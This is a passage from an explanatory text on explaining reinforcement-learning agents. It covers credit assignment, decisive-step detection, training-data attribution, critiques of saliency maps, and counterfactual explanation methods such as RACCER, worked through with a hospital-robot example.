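On the long way, the turn at the junction gets the credit and keeping left gets none. On the short way, the turn gets a credit of −2 whether or not the robot falls, so the method separates a poor decision from good luck. The credit depends on the network's forecasts. If the network had been trained on only the robot's first three trips, which all ended in a delivery, it would have forecast 10 throughout and given no credit to any step.

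Credit doesn't have to be accurate to be useful in training. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several rivals to this method, the simplest of which divides the return equally among all the steps. On the long way, the turn and keeping left would get 5 each. The robot could still learn to prefer the long way, because each trip's total is unchanged. But anyone who took the 5 as an explanation would think that keeping left had contributed half of the result, when it had contributed nothing.

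### Finding the steps that decided an episode

Researchers have also looked for decisive steps to explain trained agents. In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues assume no access to the agent's network or value estimates. They record its episodes and fit a model that predicts the final reward of each one. The model summarises every step with a memory network, uses a statistical technique called a Gaussian process to relate similar steps and similar episodes, and finishes with a weighted sum whose weights indicate how important each step is.

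To check such explanations, they devised a fidelity test:

1. Take the steps that the explanation ranks highest and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the episode exactly as it happened up to the start of that run.
3. Make the agent act at random for the length of the run.
4. Let the agent finish the episode normally and compare the final reward with the original one.

If the run takes up l of the T steps in the episode, and the reward changes by d out of a possible d_max, the score is

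$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose the run takes up 10% of the episode. If random actions there change the reward by half of the possible amount, the score is log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −1.6. If they change it by 5% of the possible amount, the score is +0.7.

Guo and colleagues' method had the best scores in all three of their games, ahead of RUDDER and several kinds of saliency. They also forced the agents to act at random at 30 steps that often mattered in earlier wins. In Pong, this lowered the win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the best of the other methods. In the other two games, the method's lead was only one or two points, less than the variation between runs.

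A step can predict the result without having caused it. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated runner tries to get past a blocker, and in one winning episode the method highlighted the runner escaping and crossing the finish line. Crossing the line predicts winning perfectly because that is how the runner wins. In a lost game of Pong, the method highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues explain that the agent was out of position, but if so, the mistake happened before those steps.

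Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, look for decisive steps by changing the agent's actions. They train a second agent, the mask, to decide at every step whether to replace the first agent's action with a random one. The mask has to do this as often as possible while keeping the expected return close to the original, so it learns to keep the agent's own action at the steps where the choice matters. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals by 5% on average and by 15% at most.

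A mask for a hospital robot that always takes the long way would randomise the choice in the hallway, since this doesn't lower the return, and leave the turn at the junction unchanged. HIGHLIGHTS ranked these two choices in the wrong order because it used the robot's value estimates, whereas the mask uses the returns the robot actually gets.

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with the one from 2021 and with two measures based on value estimates. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell when they interfered at the 10% of steps each method selected.

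| Game | Highest value estimate | Best Q-value minus average Q-value | Guo and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.4 | 36.2 | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 14.8 | 28.9 | 2.6 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 18.6 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 77.3 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

The results in the first column suggest that a high value estimate may not mark an important moment. In Pong, interfering at such moments made almost no difference, perhaps because the agent was already almost certain to win the point. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for this measure, but HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the gap between Q-values. The measure in the second column is a fairer test of that idea, and it did much better in Pong.

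The mask consistently leads, but it has a built-in advantage because it learns where random actions do harm, and the test measures the harm done by interfering. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the 2021 method reduced the win rate by 35 points in its inventors' experiment but by less than 3 here.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask can miss steps that offset each other. Suppose the agent makes a move that is 3 points worse than a random one and later a move that is 3 points better. Random actions at both steps leave the total unchanged, so the mask may randomise both, and neither move will look important. On an empty motorway, the mask has the same problem as HIGHLIGHTS. It would leave the car's actions unchanged at nearly every step, which gives a viewer little information.

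Knowing the decisive steps can help engineers improve an agent. Cheng and colleagues replayed episodes up to those steps and trained the agents further from there, which raised win rates by up to 2.4 points. *RICE* (2024) builds on this by starting new training episodes from a mixture of critical states and ordinary starting states, so that the agent explores from the critical ones without overfitting to them. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) looks for critical states in video recordings by predicting returns from the videos and then masking parts to see which ones matter.

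### Tracing a choice to the training data

The engineer can't use any of these methods to find out why the robot's estimate for the wet floor was 5. That requires knowing which experiences shaped the estimate. With three trips, the engineer can leave out each one in turn. Without the third trip, the estimate for the short way would still be 0 and the robot would prefer the long way, so that trip explains its preference for the short way.

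Real agents learn from millions of steps, and nobody can retrain them once for every step. Rachum and colleagues describe a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2025, which estimates the effect of a training record from gradients instead. Let f be any quantity that depends on the agent's parameters θ, such as the probability of an action. Let L_z be the loss that training tries to reduce on record z, and let α be the step size. One training step on z then changes f by roughly

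$$-\alpha\, \nabla_\theta f \cdot \nabla_\theta L_z$$

This is positive when the change that suits the record also raises f. We can check the estimate with the actor-critic robot from the beginning. One trip by the long way raised its only parameter, θ, by 0.75. At θ = 0, the probability of taking the long way rises by 0.25 per unit of θ, so the estimated effect of the trip is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. The probability actually rose from 0.50 to 0.68, an increase of 0.18.

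Rachum and colleagues suggest using a measure of a recurring behaviour as f. An engineer could then search for the records from which a car learned to tailgate. However, if the agent was collecting its own data, the estimate includes a record's direct effect on the parameters but not its effect on what the agent experienced later. Had the robot not been lucky on its third trip, for example, it would have made different choices afterwards and had different experiences.

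Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, do retrain, but they remove whole groups of similar experiences at once. They study agents with two goals that a user can weight, such as a simulated running robot that should be fast and save energy. They record 25 episodes of the trained agent, cut them into segments of 20 steps, and sort the segments into clusters of similar movements. They then train one copy of the agent on all the segments and further copies that each lack one cluster. With equal weight on both goals, the running robot's copies achieved these returns:

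| Segments used to train the copy | Return for speed | Return for saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| All except cluster 0 (short, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| All except cluster 1 (longer strides) | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| All except cluster 2 (long, fast strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without the slow hops the copy runs faster and uses more energy, and without the fastest strides it does the reverse. Since the researchers identified the movements by watching them, the numbers and the pictures support each other. (The paper's discussion describes the effect of removing cluster 0 the wrong way round.)

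The copies aren't always close to the original agent. For a swimming robot trained mainly to save energy, the original's return on its other goal was 51, while the return of the copy trained on all the segments was 70. Leaving out a single cluster gave returns between 50 and 86, so the copying error was about as large as the largest effect the method measured. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that the copies may behave differently from the original, and that a drop in both returns may only mean that the remaining data was poor.

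Their clusters also come from what the trained agent does, not from the data it learned from, so they can show that slow hops save energy but not which experiences the robot learned to hop from.

### Credit in training and credit for the result

The credit an action received during an agent's training can have the opposite sign to the credit it should have received. The hospital robot's estimate for the short way rose to 5 after a lucky crossing, but the decision to cross has a credit of −2 when calculated from accurate forecasts.

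The engineer needs the robot's estimate of 5 to explain why the robot now prefers the wet floor. The −2 can't explain that preference, because it played no part in the robot's training. The hospital manager needs the −2 to decide whether robots should cross wet floors at all. If the manager took the 5 as evidence that crossing is a good idea, more robots would fall.

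## Why methods built for classifiers transfer poorly

Saliency maps and the SHAP package began as tools for explaining classifiers and similar programs, which sort inputs such as photographs or loan applications into categories. Engineers could apply them to agents almost unchanged. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy network does much the same job as a classifier, because it takes in features and produces a single choice. A method that alters the input and records how the output changes works the same way whether the output is "cat" or "turn left".

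Attribution can therefore show what a policy network responds to at one step. In the experiment with hint pixels in Atari games, the maps showed which agents relied on the hints. Problems arise when someone uses maps of single steps to explain an agent's behavior over a whole episode.

### How an agent's task differs from a classifier's

A person training a classifier can mark each answer right or wrong immediately, but an agent's action may lead to rewards or penalties many steps later. A heat map of the current input doesn't show these delayed effects, such as a hospital robot's penalty for a fall.

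An agent's actions also affect which states it meets next, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph doesn't change which photograph it gets next. Small effects on an agent's actions can therefore build up. Suppose that hiding a feature changes the agent's action at 1 step in 100, independently at each step. An average over steps would rank the feature as unimportant. But in an episode of 200 steps, the chance that the agent acts differently at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and from then on it may visit states it would otherwise never have reached.

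The causes of an action can lie outside the current input. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with an agent that must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, on a grid where stepping on ice carries a small risk of a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, a good answer might be that it picked up the blue key earlier, that it is heading for a distant lock, or that it accepts the risk of the ice because it puts speed ahead of safety.

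Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the current features can't fully explain an agent's action. This is true of an agent with memory, such as the one that plays Sokoban, because the same picture can lead it to different moves. It is too strong for an agent without memory, whose network computes the action probabilities from the current input alone. An earlier key or a distant lock can affect that agent's choice only through the input or through the weights that training produced. A heat map of such an agent doesn't show why the network responds to its input as it does, but neither does a heat map of a classifier.

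Actions usually have no correct label, because several may be equally good and the best one depends on what the agent does afterwards. Someone testing a classifier can check whether the saliency map for "dog" highlights the dog, but most moves in a game have no comparable answer. The chess test of SARFA avoided this problem by using puzzles with a single correct move. An agent also has no fixed set of training examples, which some methods need, for instance to judge whether an altered input is realistic. Users of these methods have to collect states by running the agent, and the states they get depend on its policy.

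Altering an input may also produce a state that the agent can never reach. A photograph with a grey patch over one corner is still a possible photograph, but a Pong frame with a smeared ball matches no position in the game, and the network never trained on frames like it. The impossible road signs in the driverless car example are another case of this problem.

### 46 claims and three experiments

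Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined what researchers had inferred from saliency maps of agents. From a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that used such maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. They ran an additional experiment for only three of the claims.

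Some of these claims were untestable as stated. One was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could show that the agent had not "misunderstood". Another was that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. All eight claims that Atrey and colleagues took from the paper by Greydanus and colleagues lacked an experiment to test them, including the claim that the Pong agent had learned a precise series of moves.

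The three exceptions are more convincing. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps led researchers to suspect that an agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual path. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, an agent tended to shoot from the far left, which helped it clear a triangular group of ships. When the researchers inverted the triangle, it shot from the left again and failed. In Seaquest, another group suspected that their agent had not learned to surface for air. They watched it play more games and found it mostly died of suffocation.

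### Changing the picture or changing the game

A video game keeps a record of where everything is, which Atrey and colleagues call the game state, and draws each picture from it. The agent sees only the picture. Saliency methods alter the picture after the game has drawn it, while claims about tunnels or enemies concern the game itself. Atrey and colleagues therefore separate three kinds of change:

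| Kind of change | Picture | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise to the pixels |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring a wall, so that a tunnel is still a tunnel |
| "Fat-hand" | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else, which alters several things at once |

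Most saliency methods distort the input. To make semantics-preserving changes instead, the researchers used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets a user set every object's position. They trained agents on two games and used three methods to draw saliency maps for each: the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, one that paints over one object at a time, and one that calculates how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

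In Breakout, the popular claim was that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map for this agent highlighted the tunnel strongly. If the map did this because the agent recognised a tunnel, the highlighting should have stayed about the same when the tunnel moved. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole wall sideways by various distances. The highlighting weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle left, in case their position relative to the tunnel mattered, but the original pattern still didn't return.

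This is a good reason to doubt that the map shows a general skill of aiming at tunnels. It is weaker evidence about what the agent does, because the test measured the highlighting and not where the shots went. The agent might have aimed at the moved tunnel even though the map failed to show it. Or it might have learned to aim at tunnels only on the side where it usually digs them, in which case the claim would still be true of the games it plays.

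The second game was Amidar, where the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the score shows how far the player has got. The researchers tried four changes to the displayed score:

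- They froze it at a value between 0 and 200.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down.
- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.

Each change affected the agent's reward differently, usually because the agent died early, but the highlighting of the score stayed close to its original pattern. For the object method, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was between 0.04 and 0.27. Even the largest of these means that one accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. (The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but in its own table three of the four are significant, though weak.)

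The score seems to have mattered, as the maps indicated, but they couldn't show how. An agent that uses the score to track time could have the same map as one that plays badly whenever it sees unfamiliar digits. The experiment doesn't fully separate these two cases either, because no real game of Amidar starts at 3,000 points and counts down, so some of the harm may have come from the unfamiliar display.

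The last test checked whether Amidar's enemies were highlighted more when they came near the player, as they seemed to be. Over 1,000 frames, the object method showed no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its highlighting, with correlations from −0.30 to +0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther, the correlations were closer to zero, between −0.06 and +0.04, which shows how easily viewers can see a pattern in a moving heat map when there isn't one.

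Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for the blurring method either, but their table contains a weak one. Distance and brightness had correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, meaning that nearer enemies were somewhat brighter on the maps. Most of this correlation disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, and it remained significant for only one, at −0.13. Distance was perhaps correlated with something else that affected the maps, such as the player's position on the board.

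### Checking the maps against the network

A map can't be faithful to a network if it would look the same whatever the network had learned. Researchers had already used this idea to check maps of image classifiers. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied it to DQN agents in four Atari games. They compared five saliency methods, including SARFA and the blurring method, and tested each of them as follows:

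1. Draw the map for the trained agent in some state.
2. Replace the weights in the network's output layer with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, and repeat for 1,000 states in each game.

The map should change a lot at step 2, since the output layer has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. With the blurring method, it changed only a little. Huber and colleagues tried covering areas in black instead of blurring them, which made almost no difference. When they changed the formula to measure only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. This supports the criticism of the blurring method that led to SARFA.

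Most of the other methods passed, but passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned. The map could still highlight the wrong things, so Huber and colleagues ran a second test. They covered the whole frame and then uncovered about 1.2% of the pixels at each step, starting with the areas the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly.

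For a classifier, the output to measure is its confidence in its answer. A DQN agent's Q-values are harder to use because they combine how good the situation is with how good the action is. Covering part of the screen can lower all of them without changing the agent's preference, as removing the white queen did in the chess position. Huber and colleagues therefore measured both the Q-value, to capture the agent's estimate of the situation, and the advantage, to capture its preference for the action. They covered parts of the screen with plain black and with random noise.

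The table gives the average scores for the Pac-Man agent, where higher is better. Occlusion, the simplest method, slides a plain patch across the frame and records how the chosen action's Q-value changes.

| Output measured | Covering | Blurring | SARFA | Occlusion | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | Black | 0.66 | 0.83 | 3.08 | 0.53 |
| Advantage | Black | 0.15 | 1.70 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
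| Q-value | Noise | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Advantage | Noise | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.52 | −0.22 |

When the test covered parts of the image in black, occlusion was best at finding what affected the agent's estimate of the state's value, and SARFA was best at finding what affected its choice of action. When the test used noise instead, both did worse than a random map. Huber and colleagues then rebuilt the SARFA maps using noise and the occlusion maps using grey patches. The new maps did well on the noise test, but their scores on the black test dropped to about the level of a random map. Scores also varied greatly from state to state. For example, occlusion's score of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2.

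A saliency map seems to show how sensitive an agent is to one kind of damage, and the agent's sensitivity to another kind may be quite different. This is a problem for fidelity tests like the one Guo and colleagues devised, which *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the common approach. The result can depend on how the researcher replaces the parts the explanation picked out.

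Checking a method against a known answer would avoid this. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only where they had inserted the feature themselves. It proposes using a simulated Atari console, a complicated system whose workings are fully known. Tests on the console could show whether an attribution method gives right answers about the console, but they would not by themselves show what a trained agent's network relies on.

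### Counterfactual explanations for a loan and for an agent

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case in which the output would have been different. Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan if the applicant's income minus half of their debt is at least 25 (in thousands of euros). An applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 10 scores 23 and is rejected. They would have got the loan with an income of 30 or a debt of 6. The first change is smaller, so the explanation would be "with an income of 30, you would have got the loan".

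Software can find such cases by minimising a sum of two terms:

$$L(x') = \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f is the classifier and y′ is the result the applicant wanted. The first term is large if the altered application doesn't get that result, and the second is large if the altered application differs a lot from the real one. Later methods may also require that only a few features change, that fixed ones such as country of origin stay the same, or that changes respect cause and effect, so that an applicant who gains a master's degree also gets older.

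The obvious way to adapt counterfactual explanations to agents is to treat the state as the input and the action as the output. GANterfactual-RL, a method from 2023, groups states by the action the agent takes in them, then trains a neural network to turn a state from one group into a similar-looking state from another.

For an agent, though, a similar state may be impossible to reach. If two chess positions are identical except that one pawn stands a square further back in the second, no sequence of moves leads from the first to the second, because pawns can't move backward. Gajcin and Dusparic show a real case in which a method designed for classifiers was used to find a position where a certain chess move would be best. The resulting position looked much like the original but couldn't be reached from it by legal play. They argue that for agents, the distance between two states should depend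 on how many actions separate them.

This is clearly right if the user wants advice on what to do next, but less clearly so if they just want to understand a choice. "If the floor had been dry, the robot would have taken the short way" is a good answer for the visitor, although the robot can't dry the floor. The state has to be one that could occur, but the robot needn't be able to reach it from the junction.

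Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish counterfactual statements about the past ("had your income been higher") from prefactual ones about the future ("if you raise your income"). The same calculation produces both for a loan classifier, but for an agent, a counterfactual requires a search through what it could have done earlier, and a prefactual requires a search through what could happen next.

A counterfactual explanation of an agent's action could also change more than the features of a state, such as the agent's goal. A passenger in a driverless taxi might wonder why it is taking a long route. The answer could be that the taxi is on its way to collect someone else, and would have gone directly if its current goal had been to deliver this passenger. This kind of explanation requires an agent to have separate goals that someone can switch, and many agents don't.

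### Searching through what the agent could do

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, built a method that searches for counterfactual states by trying out actions. Starting from the state the user asks about, it builds a tree of possible action sequences and scores each sequence A by three costs:

$$L = \alpha\,R + \beta\,F + \gamma\,S$$

- R, for reachability, is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
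- F, for fidelity, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself.
- S, for stochastic certainty, is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes the requested action at the end. The method estimates this by running the sequence several times, since chance events may interfere.

Fidelity is meant to prevent one kind of misleading answer. Suppose an agent can open a door with either a red or a blue key and nearly always fetches the blue one. A user asks why it isn't going to the door now. The red key is two actions away, and the agent would take those actions with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The blue key is four actions away, and the agent would take each of those actions with a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that a sequence can have at most 20 actions, each route works in nine runs out of ten, and the three costs have equal weight.

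| Answer | R | F | S | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It would go to the door if it had the red key" | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| "It would go to the door if it had the blue key" | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The method picks the blue key, although it is farther away, because that is what the agent would normally fetch.

The researchers compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small games. In one, the agent has to get a clear shot at a dragon on a five-by-five grid, where trees and walls can grow back. In the other, it crosses a partly frozen lake. They tested a fully trained agent and one trained for a tenth as long.

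| | GANterfactual-RL, full training | RACCER, full training | GANterfactual-RL, short training | RACCER, short training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon: found an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Dragon: answer is a possible state | 76% | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Dragon: agent takes the requested action there | 58% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Lake: found an answer | 100% | 80.75% | 100% | 43.5% |
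| Lake: answer is a possible state | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lake: agent takes the requested action there | 46% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

RACCER's scores are perfect by design, because it moves only through states that the game allows and discards any state in which the agent doesn't take the requested action. GANterfactual-RL's figures are more informative. It often gave false answers, and it got worse with the poorly trained agents, perhaps because their actions were partly random. The method uses those actions as labels, so the groups of states became hard to tell apart.

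RACCER's weakness is that it often gives no answer. Gajcin and Dusparic say that it performs comparably on both agents, but on the lake its success rate fell from about 81% to under 44%. They defend the failures for the fully trained agents by pointing out that many concern actions such an agent would never take, including 80 of the 123 failures in the dragon game. But a user may still ask why the agent didn't take one of those actions, and RACCER doesn't give the useful answer that the agent wouldn't take it in any situation.

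In a study with 121 participants, people who had seen RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's. They were no better at choosing which of two agents suited a given purpose (53% correct against 59%, where guessing would give 50%). The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind helped.

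Small grids are also much easier to search than most real tasks. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a software library called EARL and tries it on a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages, and each state has 38 features. EARL contains GANterfactual-RL, the original RACCER and two faster versions of RACCER. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for past actions that would have led to one.

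| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Share of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under a millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training before it could produce explanations, while the other three methods needed none. All four found an explanation for 99% of the states, but the task was easier than before because any change of action counted as a success. The agent chooses two stations and a number of bikes, so an explanation could qualify by showing when the agent would move six bikes instead of seven.

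The last column is the most worrying, because even the original RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. A loan applicant who is told that a slightly higher income would have been enough learns what stood in the way, but a scheme manager who sees a state with 12 differences still has to work out which of them mattered. Requiring the state to be reachable may make this many differences unavoidable, because each action in a live system changes many things at once and demand keeps shifting in the meantime. Gajcin and colleagues have not tested whether users find these explanations helpful.

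### From a hypothesis to an explanation

Saliency maps can still be useful. Atrey and colleagues recommend them for exploration, and their Amidar study is a good example. Someone watching the agent play would have had little reason to suspect that the displayed score affected it. The maps suggested that it did, and an experiment then showed that changing the score changed the agent's performance.

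To make such ideas testable, Atrey and colleagues suggest stating them in a fixed form:

> {Concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards that tunnel. Written this way, the claim predicts where the ball will go, which a map of a single frame can't show.

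A suitable test would change the game so that rival hypotheses predict different actions, and then record what the agent does. In Breakout, a researcher could start the agent from three versions of the same wall, with the tunnel in its usual place, filled in, or on the other side. If the agent aims at tunnels, its shots should follow the tunnel. If it has only learned that shots to the upper left score well, it should aim there in all three versions. The same approach would work for Pong. If the Pong agent has only memorised its moves, it should start to lose to an opponent that plays differently.

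If the agent passed such a test, that would be strong evidence, especially if it aimed at tunnels in places where it had never dug one. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an agent that always digs on the left may never have seen a wall with a tunnel on the right, and its response could be as meaningless as its response to a blurred ball. In that case, comparing the usual wall with the filled-in one would be fairer, because the agent sees both in normal play. Agents with memory need extra care, since they may retain information from before the researcher changed the game. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well on such agents.

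## Whether the value estimate is the reason for the action

Saying that an agent acted because it expected a higher return is a causal claim. It implies that a different value estimate could have led to a different action. This is true of only some agents, depending on how the agent's program uses the estimate.

### Where the estimate enters the choice

A Q-learning robot chooses its actions using only its value estimates. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that Q-learning has no explicit representation of a policy. After three trips, the hospital robot takes the short way because its estimate for that route is 5 and its estimate for the long way is 2.25. If an engineer overwrites the 5 with a 2, the robot takes the long way. If the engineer writes 50 instead, the robot still takes the short way, because its choice depends only on which estimate is higher.

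An engineer could change the estimate of the actor-critic robot's critic from 7.5 to −1,000, or delete the critic, and the robot's probability of taking the long way would still be 0.68. This critic also gives only one number for the whole junction, so it couldn't rank the two routes without a way to predict where each one leads.

Other agents search ahead before they act. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value estimate, which predicts the result. Before moving, the program explores many possible continuations and compares its available moves using the average value estimate of the positions it reaches after each one. The value estimates that affect its choice are therefore mostly those of later positions.

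The network's two outputs can contradict each other. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives an example in which the policy output picks a winning move while the value output predicts a loss. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) measures such disagreement in small games such as Connect Four. It derives a second policy, π_v, from the value estimates and compares it with the network's own policy, π_p:

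$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p \,\|\, \pi_v)$$

With two moves, this measure is 0 if both policies give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and about 1.76 if π_v gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead. AlphaZero played considerably worse when it sampled moves from its policy output without search. A good explanation of its moves would therefore have to include what the search found.

### How a critic shapes an actor

While the actor-critic robot is learning, the critic's estimates do affect its policy. If the critic's estimate for the junction had been 10 instead of 7.5, the long way's return of 9 would have been 1 below the estimate. The parameter θ would have fallen by 0.5, and the probability of taking the long way would have dropped to 0.38 instead of rising to 0.68.

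This error cancels out over many trips. The table shows the average change in θ at the robot's starting policy, where it takes each route half the time.

| Critic's estimate | After a trip by the long way | After a trip by the short way | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.5 | −3.0 | +0.75 |
| 7.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 10 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +0.75 |

In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) study how much the critic matters when the average change is the same. Their agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions in several versions of a task, and the same action is best in every version. They prove that the agent eventually settles on that action whether it has no critic, an accurate critic for each version, or one critic that can't tell the versions apart.

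But it may take very different paths to get there. In one of their examples, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in an easy version and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. If the agent tries all the actions equally often, a critic that doesn't distinguish between the versions estimates the value of both at 0.55. The worst action in the easy version earns more than this, so it becomes more likely, while the best action in the hard version earns less and becomes less likely.

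Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so the path it takes affects the final policy. Liu and colleagues tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Giving the critic, but not the actor, the identity of the current level raised the agents' overall score on new levels by 21% or 41%, depending on the design.

The errors cancel only if the algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate from a return the agent actually received. Many algorithms fill in part of that return with the critic's own predictions, so an error there can push the actor in the wrong direction on average. In DDPG, one of the actor-critic methods that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, the actor learns directly to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A lasting error in that critic can become a lasting fault in the actor. (Some agents, including many language models,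 learn without a critic, so there is no such estimate to cite.)

### One value, two possible futures

People who ask why an agent did something often want to know what it was trying to achieve. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call this the intended outcome. They cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. They argue that nobody can recover an agent's intended outcomes from its value estimates after training.

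Their example is a small decision tree. From the start, s₀, the agent goes up to s₁ or down to s₂ and receives no reward. At s₁, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1. At s₂, going up earns 1 and going down earns 2. Without discounting, the best return is 2, which the agent can get by going up twice or down twice. Someone who knows only that s₀ has a value of 2 can't tell which path the agent will take.

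From this, Yau and colleagues derive a theorem: if a task has more than one optimal policy, no method can produce this kind of explanation for an agent that has already been through ordinary training. The theorem is broader than its proof, which considers only the single value at s₀. The full Q-table contains six values:

| State | Go up | Go down |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 2 |
| s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 |

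Suppose we have this table, know where each action leads, and know that the agent goes up whenever two actions are tied. We can then work out that it will go up at s₀ and again at s₁. If it instead tosses a coin to break ties, each path has a probability of one half, and these probabilities completely describe what the agent will do.

We need the table, the rule for ties and a model of the environment to work out the agent's path. Without the rule, both paths remain possible. The table and the rule aren't enough without the model. If going up from s₀ led to s₂ and going down led to s₁, every entry in the table would stay the same, but the agent would go up and then down.

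The example shows that we can't tell from an agent's values alone where it is heading. It may still be possible to tell if we also know the trained agent's policy and have a good simulator, as we do for most agents that play games.

A better argument for the researchers' approach is that a simulation shows what will happen but doesn't show what the value estimate was based on. A simulation of the hospital robot taking the short route would show it falling two times in ten, but the robot's value estimate of 5 doesn't account for any falls.

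### Belief maps

To record what an estimate is based on, Yau and colleagues give the agent a second table during training, which they call a belief map. For each state and action, the map H(s,a) contains a discounted count of the states and actions that the estimate assumes will follow. The agent updates it at the same time as the Q-value:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(1_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\bigr), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

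Here 1_{s,a} is a table that records the current state and action with a 1 and has a 0 everywhere else. The rule is the Q-learning rule with this table in place of the reward.

We can work this out for the hospital robot, again with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The method requires each entry in the map to have a fixed reward, so a safe crossing and a fall need separate entries.

| Estimate | Take the long way (reward 0) | Keep left (reward 10) | Cross safely (reward 10) | Fall (reward −10) | Q-value |
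|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way, after trip 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long way, after trip 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
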